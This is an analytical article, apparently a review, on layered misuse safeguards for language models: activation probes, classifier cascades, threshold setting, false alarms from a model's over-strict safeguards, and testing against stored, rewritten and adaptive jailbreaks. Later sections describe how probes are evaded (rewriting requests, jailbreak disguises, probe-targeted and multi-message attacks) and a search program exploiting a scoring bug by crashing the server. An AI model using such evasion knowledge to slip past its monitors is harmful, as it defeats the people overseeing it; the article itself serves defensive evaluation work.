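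The probe then reduced the safeguard's compute eightfold. In the cascade of external classifiers, the first stage accounted for 77% of the 27.8 points, or about 21.4, and the second stage for the other 6.4. Replacing the first stage with a probe that uses almost no compute leaves the 6.4, and escalating 5.5% of exchanges instead of 10% reduces that to 3.5, the published figure. Nearly all of the remaining compute is therefore used to run the external classifier on about one exchange in eighteen.

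The system could run on even less compute. On the stored attacks, a probe combined with the Haiku classifier outperformed the classifier alone while using a hundredth of its compute, which implies that about one exchange in a hundred reached the classifier. The production system escalates more than five times that share. A lower escalation threshold takes more compute but lets the classifier examine more of the attacks, which is probably worthwhile when attackers can adapt to the safeguard.

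### Why layers do not simply multiply

Multiplying the miss rates of two layers to get their combined miss rate assumes that either detector can block an attack by itself and that their mistakes are unrelated. Under those assumptions, a probe that misses 5% of attacks and a classifier that misses 10% would together miss 0.5%. The first assumption is false in a cascade, because the classifier never runs on an attack that the probe misses.

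Suppose people make 1,000 attacks. The probe escalates 950 of them and the classifier catches 90% of those, so the system catches 855, or 85.5%. A better classifier would raise the total, but even a perfect one would catch only the 950 attacks that the probe escalates, or 95%.

Now suppose that both detectors run on everything and either can block. If their mistakes are independent, the classifier catches 45 of the 50 attacks that the probe misses, so the system catches 995 of the 1,000. The protection is better, but the classifier has to run on all traffic again, which brings back most of the computation. False alarms also add up. If each detector wrongly flags one harmless exchange in 1,000 and they rarely flag the same one, the system wrongly blocks almost two harmless exchanges in 1,000.

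Real detectors' mistakes are rarely independent. Suppose again that the probe misses 50 attacks and the classifier, run on everything, would miss 100. The number of attacks the combined system misses then depends on how many both would miss.

| Attacks that both detectors miss | Caught if either can block | Caught if both must flag |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (independent mistakes) | 995 | 855 |
| 40 (heavy overlap) | 960 | 890 |
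| 50 (complete overlap) | 950 | 900 |

Misses shared by the probe and the classifier have opposite effects in the two arrangements. When either detector can block on its own, an attack succeeds only if both miss it, so shared misses reduce protection. When both must flag an attack before it is blocked, it succeeds if either misses it. Shared misses then help, because two misses on the same attack let through one attack instead of two.

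To calculate how much a second layer adds, the developer has to run both detectors on the same attacks and count how many each one misses and how many both miss. The number that both miss can't be calculated from the two detection rates alone.

### How much the mistakes overlap

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared their detectors' scores on stored red-teaming exchanges using Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how similarly two detectors rank the exchanges by score. A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no overall tendency to agree. The correlation was lower between the probe and the Haiku classifier than between the two external classifiers.

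This result was not certain in advance, because the researchers had trained all three detectors on the same kind of data, and the probe had learned from labels that another external classifier produced. The likely explanation is that the external classifiers take text as input, while the probe takes activations.

Adding the probe's score to the classifier's reduced the number of successful attacks by more than adding another external classifier did. This is better evidence that the probe is useful than the low correlation between the probe's scores and the classifier's, because a detector that gave random scores would also have a correlation near zero and would be worthless.

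Low correlation helps at the second stage, where the system averages the two logits, because one detector is more likely to give an attack a high score that makes up for the other's low score. At the first stage, low correlation is a disadvantage, because the probe fails to escalate some attacks that the classifier would have caught. Anthropic limits these misses by setting the escalation threshold low. In the month of real traffic, the probe escalated about 110 exchanges for every one that the system would have refused.

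Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker can shape the model's text much more easily than its activations. This is plausible but has little direct evidence, because nobody had designed the stored attacks to get past this probe. Kramár and colleagues found that their own methods did not significantly reduce the success of attacks adapted to the safeguard.

### Google DeepMind's two thresholds

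The cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested for cyberattack requests gives the probe more authority. It has two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, and the probe decides by itself whenever its score $z$ is clearly low or clearly high:

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{allow} & \text{if } z \le \tau_1 \\ \text{ask a language model} & \text{if } \tau_1 < z < \tau_2 \\ \text{block} & \text{if } z \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

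The language model is an ordinary Gemini model prompted to classify the request. It returns a verdict instead of a logit, and the verdict replaces the probe's score.

The language model therefore never reviews a request with a very high probe score. This avoids a call to the model for each obvious attack, but obvious attacks are rare in real traffic, so it probably saves few calls. It also means the system cannot correct the probe's highest-scoring false alarms, whereas in Anthropic's system the classifier can still outweigh them.

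A simple way to choose the thresholds is to defer to the language model on every prompt whose score is within a fixed distance of the probe's usual threshold. Kramár and colleagues found a better method, which takes into account that mistakes may be more common on one side of that threshold than on the other. It starts by sending every prompt in a validation set to the language model. It then hands prompts back to the probe, which allows those with the lowest scores and blocks those with the highest. At each step, it takes prompts from whichever end of the score range adds less error per language model call avoided. If the next 100 prompts at the bottom would add one mistake and the next 100 at the top would add four, it takes the bottom 100.

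Leaving some prompts to the probe sometimes reduces the total error, because the probe correctly classifies some prompts that the language model gets wrong. The best cascade therefore sends only part of the traffic to the language model. Sending more makes the cascade less accurate and more expensive to run.

A developer could hit an exact budget by assigning each prompt at random to one of two pairs of thresholds. Kramár and colleagues warn against this for misuse detection, because an attacker could repeat a request until it got a favourable decision by chance. The cascade with the lowest error doesn't need randomness.

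That cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and had a lower error than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. That cost is hard to reconcile with the 8% figure. If all prompts cost the same, deferring 8% would cost about a twelfth as much as running Flash on everything. An appendix to the same paper gives the deferral rate as about 3%, which would still cost about a thirty-third as much. Shorter deferred prompts could explain the remaining gap, since some prompts in the test ran to more than 900,000 tokens.

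The improvement in accuracy is also uncertain, because the error bars are wide and overlap for most points on the cost curve. The researchers drew the curve by trying different thresholds on the test data, which may favour the cascade slightly, although they don't consider this a problem. The result is good evidence that a cascade can roughly match Flash for a small fraction of the cost, but much weaker evidence that the cascade is more accurate.

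The paper's text overstates how well the probes did on their own. It says that one probe, a rolling-window design scored with the MultiMax rule, outperformed all the language models. In the main results table, that probe has an error of 2.50%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash has 2.04%, the lowest in the table, and Gemini 2.5 Pro has 2.21%. The only language model that did worse than the probe was the smaller Flash-Lite, at 3.71%.

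The ranking depends on how the researchers weight different mistakes. Under an earlier weighting, which counted missed attacks a fifth as much, the ordinary rolling-window probe beat all three language models, with an error of 0.88% compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash.

That probe and Flash also fail on different prompts, so a cascade can use each to correct some of the other's errors. In the main results, the probe missed 26% of the attacks that unfolded over several messages, compared with 14% for Flash. The probe wrongly flagged 7% of short, harmless security questions that resembled attacks, while Flash flagged 14%.

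### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI built its two-tier biology monitor, a fast topic filter followed by a slower check, before it started using activation probes. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduced a new family of models in July, and OpenAI added probes, which it calls activation classifiers, for two of them, Sol and Terra.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September for a more capable model, describes a system with two tiers. The first tier still checks whether a conversation is about biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. It now uses both topic classifiers that read the model's activations and an updated version of the older kind. If any of these classifiers flags a conversation, the system escalates it to the second tier, a language model that OpenAI trained to reason about safety. This model assigns the response to a threat category and blocks it if the category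 is high-risk.

Anthropic's first stage screens for harm, while OpenAI's screens for subject matter. A homework question about how vaccines work is about biology, so OpenAI's first tier should escalate it, while Anthropic's probe should give it a low score. A topic filter probably sends more harmless conversations to the second tier, but topic is easier to classify than harm because it doesn't depend on what the user wants.

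Letting any one classifier escalate a conversation also means the system can catch more misuse. Suppose one topic classifier flags 95% of the conversations that need checking and another flags 90%. If their misses are independent, both miss only 0.5% of those conversations, and the second tier can examine the rest. The extra false alarms at this stage use compute but don't block users' answers.

OpenAI applies activation classifiers in a second way for higher-risk uses. If the activations suggest that Astra may be about to produce something harmful, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check runs. It blocks the answer if the check confirms the harm and otherwise resumes sending it, so a false alarm only delays the answer.

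| Developer | First stage | What the first stage can do alone | Second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Probe that looks for harm in the exchange | Allow | Fine-tuned classifier, averaged with the probe |
| Google DeepMind, in tests | Probe that looks for cyberattack requests in the prompt | Allow or block | Prompted language model, whose verdict is final |
| OpenAI | Several classifiers that look for a topic | Allow | Safety reasoning model, whose verdict is final |

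For biology, OpenAI trains Astra's own refusals separately from the classifiers, with the stated aim of making the safeguards' mistakes less correlated. This aim makes sense because an attack has to get past both the refusals and the classifiers. Separate training is a reasonable approach, but Anthropic's results suggest that each safeguard's input matters too. Its probe ranked attacks differently from its external classifiers, even though they learned from similar data.

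## Setting thresholds and counting false alarms

The bypass rate is the share of attacks that get past a safeguard. A developer could reduce it to zero by blocking every answer, so it is meaningful only alongside the refusal rate at which the developer measured it. Kramár and colleagues' results for their rolling-window probe at two settings show how much the same design's performance can vary.

| Rolling-window probe | Stricter setting | More lenient setting |
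|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.21% |
| False alarms on short, legitimate security questions | 6.71% | 2.01% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.58% | 16.71% |
| Attacks rewritten by a language model missed | 42.46% | 69.61% |

Someone who reports only the misses could truthfully say that this probe misses one short attack in twelve, or one in six. The threshold may not explain the whole difference, because the researchers chose the best of 100 training runs for each setting and may have picked a different run each time.

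### Calibrating on ordinary conversations

To compare detectors fairly, researchers first calibrate them so that the same share of ordinary conversations would be refused under each one. They run each detector on a large collection of ordinary conversations, record the highest score in each conversation, and set the threshold so that the chosen share of conversations would cross it. With 10,000 conversations and a share of 0.1%, the threshold goes just below the tenth-highest recorded score.

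If the detector flagged ten out of 10,000 conversations, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%, which is too wide a range for setting a precise threshold. With a million conversations, it would flag about 1,000 at the same rate, and the range would narrow to about 0.094% to 0.106%.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues allowed each detector to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. For their cascade of two external classifiers, they applied this allowance to the second-stage classifier running alone. The 0.1% includes any justified refusals, so it is an upper limit on the false alarm rate.

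WildChat and Claude have different users. The three systems that the researchers calibrated this way later refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of real Claude traffic. Calibrating on a public dataset made the detectors comparable and got the refusal rate roughly right, but it did not predict the exact rate on real traffic.

### Scoring real traffic without blocking it

A developer can get a better estimate from shadow deployment, in which the detector scores real traffic but its decisions have no effect. A badly chosen threshold then wastes only compute, and users don't notice it.

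Shadow deployment measures how often a detector would block. To estimate how many of those blocks would be wrong, someone has to review a sample of the flagged exchanges, so they must be stored. Anthropic gave this as one reason for storing all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days. Shadow deployment also can't show how people react to being blocked. Once blocking begins, a chemist may reword a harmless question three times and add three more flags, and an attacker can start to learn where the threshold lies.

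Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report these refusal rates for their four systems.

| System | Guarded model | Refusal rate on production traffic | Blocks per million exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.073% | 730 |
| Single exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 0.038% | 380 |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 0.036% | 360 |
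| Probe followed by the ensemble | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.050% | 500 |

The last figure comes from a shadow deployment that ran from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The others seem to come from live use. A caption in the paper's appendix attributes all four rates to the first week after deployment, but the main text describes a month-long trial for the fourth system. Most likely, the caption was written for the three older systems and not updated for the newest one.

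The two rates therefore come from different models, users and dates, and probably different methods, so the gap between 0.036% and 0.050% is weak evidence that the newest system is stricter. The newest system had the fewest serious vulnerabilities per query in tests with human attackers, but if it does refuse about 40% more traffic than the cascade before it, some of that added robustness could come from a lower threshold. The comparison with the oldest pair of classifiers is more convincing, because the newest system did better on both refusal rate and vulnerabilities per query.

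Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.05%, about a third lower than the 0.073% they measured for their own version of Sharma and colleagues' 2025 design. They also compare this rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. The nearly eightfold difference is not a reliable measure of improvement, because the 0.38% was an increase in refusals, not a total rate, and was too small to distinguish from chance.

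### Why most blocks are mistakes

A refusal rate of 0.05% sounds negligible, but harmful requests may be much rarer still. Suppose that 20 out of a million exchanges are harmful. The system blocks 500. Even if it catches all 20, the other 480 blocks are mistakes, so at most 4% of blocks are correct. In general,

$$\text{share of blocks that are correct} = \frac{b\,r}{q}$$

where $b$ is the share of exchanges that are harmful, $r$ is the share of harmful exchanges that the system blocks, and $q$ is the refusal rate. Here that is 0.00002 × 1 / 0.0005 = 0.04. If the system caught only half of the harmful exchanges, the share would fall to 2%.

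The figure of 20 is invented, and the answer depends heavily on it.

| Harmful exchanges per million | Largest possible share of correct blocks |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4% |
| 20 | 4% |
| 200 | 40% |

If 20 exchanges per million were harmful, a developer who banned every account after one block would ban at least 24 innocent users for each guilty one, assuming each block fell on a different user. This is a good reason to look for repeated flags before acting against an account.

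Because harmful exchanges are rare, developers also can't treat a detector's output as the probability of harm in real traffic. If half of the training examples were harmful, as in one of Anthropic's earlier datasets, a logit of 3 would correspond to a 95% chance of harm among examples like those. In traffic where only 20 exchanges in a million are harmful, the same logit would correspond to about 0.04%. The usual 50% cut-off has no special meaning in real traffic, so developers set thresholds by counting refusals.

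The average also doesn't show how unevenly blocks are spread across users. If 1% of exchanges were about biology and all 480 mistakes occurred in them, the system would wrongly block 4.8% of biology exchanges. A biologist who asked 20 questions a day would lose about one answer every day, while most other users would never be blocked.

### Deciding what each mistake costs

In tests by Google's researchers, their rolling-window probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.71% of legitimate security questions, such as requests to check code for weaknesses. The 6.71% is probably ten out of 149 questions, so the true rate could be between about 4% and 12%. The probe flagged 11.48% of longer harmless conversations about security.

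Kramár and colleagues consider some false alarms on security questions acceptable but want almost none on ordinary traffic. They express this with weights of 5 for misses, 2 for false alarms on security questions and 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic. For the test results, the weighted error works out as

$$\text{error} = \frac{5m + 2s + 50f}{57}$$

where $m$ is the average miss rate over five kinds of attack, $s$ is the average false alarm rate on security conversations, and $f$ is the average false alarm rate on ordinary traffic. The rolling-window probe has rates of about 16.5%, 9.1% and 1.0%, which give an error of 2.64%.

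The weight of 50 favours ordinary users less than it seems to, because it applies to a rate and ordinary exchanges vastly outnumber attacks. One extra percentage point of false alarms counts as much as ten extra points of misses. In the invented million exchanges, one point of false alarms is about 10,000 wrongly flagged exchanges, while ten points of misses is two of the 20 attacks. Under these weights, one missed attack therefore counts as much as about 5,000 false alarms.

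The researchers originally gave misses a weight of 1, so one missed attack counted as much as 1,000 false alarms. They changed the weight after seeing few false alarms and extremely high miss rates, and they published both sets of results. Under the original weights, the probe ranks above Gemini 2.5 Flash, which drops from first place to eighth.

This reversal occurs mainly because the probe's threshold can be adjusted. The table separates the effect of changing the weights from that of retuning the probe. The 1.6% and 2.8% follow from the paper's separate error rates.

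| Detector | Error if misses count 5 | Error if misses count 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 1.32% |
| Rolling-window probe, tuned for a weight of 5 | 2.64% | 1.6% |
| Rolling-window probe, tuned for a weight of 1 | 2.8% | 0.88% |

At the probe's original threshold, Flash performs better under both sets of weights. The probe overtakes Flash only after the researchers retune it, which they did not do for Flash. Flash returns a verdict without a score, so it has no threshold to adjust, but changing its prompt has a similar effect. The researchers tried eight other prompts, which mostly exchanged misses for false alarms. Choosing a prompt to suit each set of weights would have made the comparison fairer.

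The weights also had less influence on the threshold than you would expect from the formula, because Kramár and colleagues set the threshold on validation data that contained only short attacks and ordinary short prompts. False alarms on security questions therefore counted in the final score but did not affect the threshold. None of the ordinary validation prompts involved coding, but all of the ordinary test prompts did. This difference makes the test harder and more realistic, but a developer who wants to protect security students from false alarms needs to include their questions when setting the threshold.

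### Fable 5 and the complaints about over-blocking

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it said in the launch post that it had tuned the model's safeguards to be strict and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It sent most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model, whether or not they looked suspicious, because it no longer trusted a narrow list of forbidden topics.

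Complaints began within hours. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that when its writer asked the model "What is protein?" the day after the launch, the system switched him to a weaker one. The same question soon worked normally. According to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*, the immunologist Derya Unutmaz triggered the safeguards with standard cancer terminology.

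These anecdotes show that the mistakes could be absurd, but not how common they were. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, tested Fable 5 before release and saw it switch in roughly 8% of the tasks in the company's main index. That is more than Anthropic's 5%, but benchmark tasks contain more difficult science and programming than ordinary use does.

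Fable 5's 5% can't be compared directly with Sonnet 4.5's 0.05%, because the 5% counts sessions, which can contain many exchanges, and the 0.05% counts single exchanges. If every session had 20 exchanges and each exchange had the same independent chance of a block, a 5% session rate would correspond to about 0.26% of exchanges, roughly five times the Sonnet rate rather than a hundred times. Fable 5's safeguards also covered more subjects, including cybersecurity and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers.

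A block on Fable 5 also disrupted the user less than a refusal would have, because Claude Opus 4.8, the next most capable model at the time, answered instead. Anthropic argued that this was far better for the user than no answer. But according to Anthropic's help page, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and the original question may then trigger another block. Developers who used the model through Anthropic's API got a plain refusal unless they had set up the fallback themselves.

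One safeguard initially made Fable 5 give worse answers, without notifying the user, when a request seemed to be about developing advanced language models. After strong criticism, Anthropic switched to a visible fallback within days. The company's explanation, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog, was that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false alarms. A spokesperson told Fortune in June that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. Hiding the safeguard may have reduced false alarms, but the people affected could not recognise or report them.

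### What Anthropic changed afterwards

The first major change came in July, when Fable 5 returned from a brief suspension with a new classifier aimed at a reported way around its cybersecurity safeguards. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic acknowledged that this classifier increased false alarms during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic then loosened the safeguards. In August it announced an update that reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. It expected users to notice this mostly on everyday questions, such as how to interpret lab results. With Fable 5.1 in September, it reported 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. *Made with Fable 5.1* says this was partly because the new model is allowed to help users find software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them.

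So part of the 60% came from a change in the rules. The system blocked requests to find vulnerabilities in June but permitted them in September, and this change didn't require the detector to get better at recognising harm. The 85% drop in fallbacks is also hard to interpret by itself. The detector may have improved, or Anthropic may have raised the threshold or narrowed the forbidden subjects. Only miss rates measured before and after the update could distinguish between these explanations.

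False alarms remain common enough in some fields to affect professional work. As of September, Anthropic's help page still advised against using either version of Fable 5 for professional biology research or drug development, and warned of frequent fallbacks on cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before any answer appears, including biology requests, to make organised attacks on the safeguards more expensive. It limits these charges to the subjects with the lowest false positive rates, which do not include cybersecurity.

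### How strict the threshold should be

Anthropic justifies strict thresholds as a safety margin. It sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. An attacker who fools the classifier slightly may then get only an answer from within the margin, which is unlikely to be dangerous. If the threshold were right at the edge of real harm, the same attack would produce a harmful answer.

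The harm from missed attacks is also a reason to set a stricter threshold. Suppose one missed attack is as bad as 5,000 false alarms, as the Google weights implied in the invented traffic. Doubling the refusal rate from 0.05% to 0.10% adds 500 blocks per million exchanges. That would be worthwhile if it stopped one more attack in every ten million exchanges, even though almost all the extra blocks would be mistakes. If a fallback answer is a fifth as bad for the user as a refusal, the developer could accept five times as many false alarms for each attack stopped.

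One argument for a lenient threshold is that false alarms fall mostly on biologists, doctors and security engineers, including people who defend systems against the attacks the safeguard is meant to prevent. These users can also switch to another model. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). If users move to a model with weaker safeguards, a strict threshold on Claude no longer prevents harm from their requests.

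Tightening a threshold also brings diminishing returns. Once a detector catches the obvious attacks, those it still misses look more and more like ordinary requests, so each further reduction in misses causes more false alarms than the last. Beyond some point, a developer would do better to improve the detector or add a different kind of check.

A strict threshold is easiest to justify where one successful misuse could cause mass casualties and a fallback model can still answer most harmless questions. It is harder to justify for routine debugging, where false alarms are frequent and many of the blocked requests would have caused little harm. This favours setting a different threshold for each subject and exempting people whose work the developer has verified. Anthropic has begun to offer such exemptions through a verification programme for defensive security work on its Opus models and an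 access programme for biology. An exemption lets a vaccine researcher work without interruption while the threshold stays strict for everyone else, but it also makes the researcher's account more valuable to steal.

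## Testing against stored and automated attacks

After setting the thresholds, a developer can measure how many attacks get past the safeguard. The quickest way is to replay attacks recorded during earlier tests and count the harmful answers that the new detector fails to flag. Replays need no human attackers, and they let the developer compare several designs on the same attacks. Their main weakness is that recorded attacks can't adapt to the detector the way a real attacker can.

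### Anthropic's recorded attacks

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested their detectors on roughly 7,000 recorded CBRN exchanges, all from people whose work had never been used in classifier training. This is stricter than holding back a random sample, because attackers reuse what works. If one person wrote 200 versions of the same disguise and 150 went into training, the other 50 would mostly test whether the detector could recognize a disguise it was trained on.

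A language model graded each answer for harmful detail, and additional filters excluded refusals. An attack succeeded if the answer was harmful and the detector never flagged it. About 1.4% of attacks got past the best probe, slightly more than got past the Haiku classifier. Combining the two worked much better than either alone.

The researchers don't make clear whether the 1.4% success rate is a share of all 7,000 exchanges or only of those that contained a harmful answer. The difference matters because many jailbreak attempts produce nothing harmful even without a probe. For example, if only 980 of the exchanges (14%) contained a harmful answer, a 1.4% rate across all 7,000 would mean the probe missed about 98 harmful answers, or 10% of them. If the researchers divided by harmful answers only, it would have missed about 14.

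### Why the real success rate may be higher

The researchers graded the whole answer but counted an attack as stopped if the detector flagged it at any point. They note that this may underestimate attack success. If the detector flags a 1,000-token answer at token 900, a user watching the answer appear has already seen 90% of it, but the attack still counts as stopped. A developer could avoid this by cutting each answer where the detector fires and grading only the part the user would have received.

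Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also compared layers, window lengths and loss functions on the same exchanges that they used to tune the ensemble weights and report results. Picking the best of several designs this way tends to favour one that was lucky on those exchanges, which makes its reported result look too good. If ten designs all had a true attack success rate of 1.4% and made independent errors on 7,000 attacks, the best would score about 1.2% on average. The effect here is probably smaller because the designs' errors overlap, but it could matter for a close comparison, such as the one between the probe and the Haiku classifier. Choosing the design on some red-teamers' attacks and reporting results on attacks by other red-teamers would avoid this bias.

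None of the recorded attacks targeted the new detectors, and this may have helped the probe more than the classifiers. Anthropic's earlier safeguards used external classifiers, so attackers could learn to evade a detector that reads text but had no reason to learn to evade a probe. The probe may therefore look stronger relative to the Haiku classifier than it would against attackers trying to evade both.

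Replaying attacks against the detectors alone can also miss faults elsewhere in the system. During development and red teaming, Anthropic found that infrastructure bugs could act as jailbreaks. A high classifier score won't stop an attack if a bug prevents the system from acting on the score, so a developer should replay at least some attacks through the complete system.

### Google DeepMind's disguised and rewritten attacks

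Kramár and colleagues tested their Gemini probes on cyberattack requests. Besides the long inputs described earlier, they used plain requests, known jailbreaks, conversations that gradually turned malicious, and requests that a language model had rewritten. The table shows the share that each detector missed.

| Attacks | Rolling-window probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
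| Short, plain requests | 8.58% | 8.58% | 16.01% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.41% | 8.74% | 10.64% |
| Conversations over several messages | 26.25% | 13.51% | 20.85% |
| Requests rewritten by a language model | 42.46% | 20.65% | 33.87% |

To test known jailbreaks, the researchers applied publicly available disguises to the short requests. The probe missed fewer disguised requests than plain ones, perhaps because the strange text in the disguises raised its score. A developer could check this by applying the same disguises to harmless questions. If the probe flagged those too, it would be detecting the disguises rather than the harm.

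One disguise could also work almost every time despite the 2.41% average. The jailbreak set contains 17,108 prompts. If the researchers built it from the same 431 requests used for the rewritten attacks, each request appears in about 40 disguises. The miss rate would then be about 2.4% whether each disguise worked 2.4% of the time or one worked 96% of the time and the other 39 never worked. The second case would be far more dangerous, because an attacker could use the reliable disguise for every request.

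For this reason, developers should report results separately for each family of jailbreaks. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) looks for such gaps in activation-based detectors, holding the false positive rate on harmless traffic at 5% or 1%. The study uses only published attacks that nobody has adapted to the detector, so an attacker could exploit any gap it finds by copying a known jailbreak.

The probe did much worse on conversations that spanned several messages, perhaps because its training data contained few of them. At the more lenient setting from the previous section, the same probe design missed 39.38% of these conversations and 7.67% of the known jailbreaks.

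Rewriting had the largest effect. The miss rates for plain and rewritten requests both correspond to whole numbers out of 431, so they probably cover the same requests. The probe missed about 37 of them in plain form and 183 after a single automatic rewrite by Gemini 2.5 Pro, about five times as many.

### Checking that a rewritten request is still harmful

Rewriting can remove the harm along with the suspicious wording. For example, a language model might turn a request for malware into a request for a story about a hacker. Letting that request through would be correct, and counting it as a miss would overstate how often the probe is bypassed.

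Kramár and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it got past the monitor and a language model judged the resulting answer harmful. The answer to the rewritten request had to be at least as harmful as the one that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request. A rewrite that made the request innocent would fail this check.

Automated scoring can still go wrong. The researchers used AlphaEvolve, the program-improving system that had also searched for probe designs, to improve the instructions for the rewriting model. In early runs, AlphaEvolve sometimes produced prompts so long that they crashed the server, because the scoring program counted the resulting missing answers as successes. The researchers changed the scoring to count missing answers as failures. The improved instructions raised the success rate of a single rewrite from 20% to 26%.

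### Whether repeated rewriting helps

The first version of Google's attack generator was more complicated. It gave an attacker model up to ten attempts at each request and, after each attempt, told the model whether it had got past the monitor and obtained a harmful answer. The researchers tested this version on 100 requests and ran it 20 times on each.

Ten attempts will succeed more often than one even if the attacker learns nothing, so they compared the generator with simple repetition. If $M$ out of $N$ first attempts at a request succeed, the chance that at least one of $T$ independent attempts succeeds is

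$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{M}{N}\right)^T$$

If 4 of the 20 first attempts succeeded, ten independent attempts at that rate would have an 89% chance of at least one success. Across the 100 requests, simple repetition did better than the generator with feedback. A more elaborate version that shared examples between runs beat repetition by a negligible margin. The researchers therefore used a single rewrite for each request in their main test.

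This result comes from one attacker model, which made poor use of the feedback. A person or a better search program might learn more from each failure. Kramár and colleagues found that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. They cite recent work arguing that such a reduction is extremely difficult to achieve and may be impossible.

### Attacks aimed at a particular detector

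Researchers working with an open model have full access to the model and the probe, so they can use a program to search for attacks that the probe scores as harmless, then measure how much the probe's performance falls. Users of a hosted model don't normally have this access, so the results are closer to a worst case than to a forecast of how the probe would perform in deployment.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards on two small open models from 2023. One was a linear probe on a middle layer. On ordinary prompts, it had an AUROC of 0.93, meaning that a randomly chosen harmful prompt would score higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 93% of the time. Despite this, it blocked none of the attacks designed to evade it, because their scores had fallen into the range of harmless prompts.

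*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) compares a probe with a separate text classifier for detecting prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read, such as a web page. The comparison used the open model Qwen3-4B, and each detector had a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms.

| Detector | Plain attacks caught | Attacks aimed at the probe caught |
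|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | 100% | 47.5% |
| Text classifier | 62.5% | 60% |

The attacks aimed at the probe barely affected the text classifier, which supports Anthropic's decision to combine the two kinds of detector. It also shows that a detector can look robust in a replay simply because the attacks were designed to beat something else. This is the concern about Anthropic's recorded attacks.

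*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) also reported a gap between fixed and probe-aware attacks, but Mitra has since found errors in the evaluation code that leave the paper's experimental results unsupported.

An attacker would eventually target the whole system rather than one detector. *BASIS* (2026) tests a cascade with two probes, one that detects hidden instructions and one that predicts whether the model will follow them. Attacks on the second probe could weaken the system, while attacks on the first often worked on the unprotected model but did not consistently get past the cascade. Overall, the cascade still gave meaningful protection.

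Testing the layers separately isn't a reliable substitute for attacking the complete system. Alotaibi and Ahmed used results from individual safeguards to predict how their seven-layer stack would perform. The predictions underestimated attack success in every comparison precise enough to show a difference. They also underestimated the false refusal rate, which was predicted to be 60% but measured at 83%.

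Measured protection also depends on the attack method. In the same study, a separate guard classifier reduced the success rate of one automated method from 74% to 3%, but a different method succeeded 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget. With only the first method, the researchers would have greatly overestimated the classifier's protection.

Tests of other defences show similar gaps. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports the most successful fixed attack and the most successful adaptive attack against each of several defences. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was only 11.5 percentage points. Most of these defences work differently from activation probes, so the size of the gap may differ for Anthropic's or Google's systems.

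A fixed test can lead a developer to choose the wrong defence. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares two ways of training a model to resist attacks. On the open model GPT-OSS-20B, the method that did better against fixed attacks did worse against adaptive ones, which succeeded 57.4% of the time, compared with 37.0% for the other method.

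Replaying saved prompts from an adaptive attack is a static test, because the attack was adapted to a different system. *DoubtProbe* (2026), which tests a defence that needs no access to the model's activations, makes this distinction. Its main comparison uses saved prompts, so the researchers added a separate test in which three attack programs could respond to the defence as they ran. The least successful program got through 4% of the time.

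### When a stored test stops being useful

A stored test becomes less useful as detectors approach a perfect score. In *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026), a simple linear probe has an AUROC of 1.0 on all three benchmarks. A better probe could not score higher, so a developer would need harder attacks to compare the two.

A perfect score can also come from a shortcut in the data. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) describes an earlier result in which a metadata-only baseline got a perfect score on data from a web agent. The study's remedy is to train with matched negatives, harmless examples that closely resemble the attacks. A developer can also run the test on a crude classifier that uses only prompt length or word counts. If that classifier does almost as well as the probe, the test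 is too easy.

Overlap with the training data can be harder to spot. Kramár and colleagues had 2,147 long attacks for evaluation, but removed 1,711 containing requests that also appeared in the short training data, which left 436. Developers need to compare the underlying requests to find this kind of overlap. A search for identical prompts would have found nothing, because the surrounding code made each long prompt different from its short counterpart.

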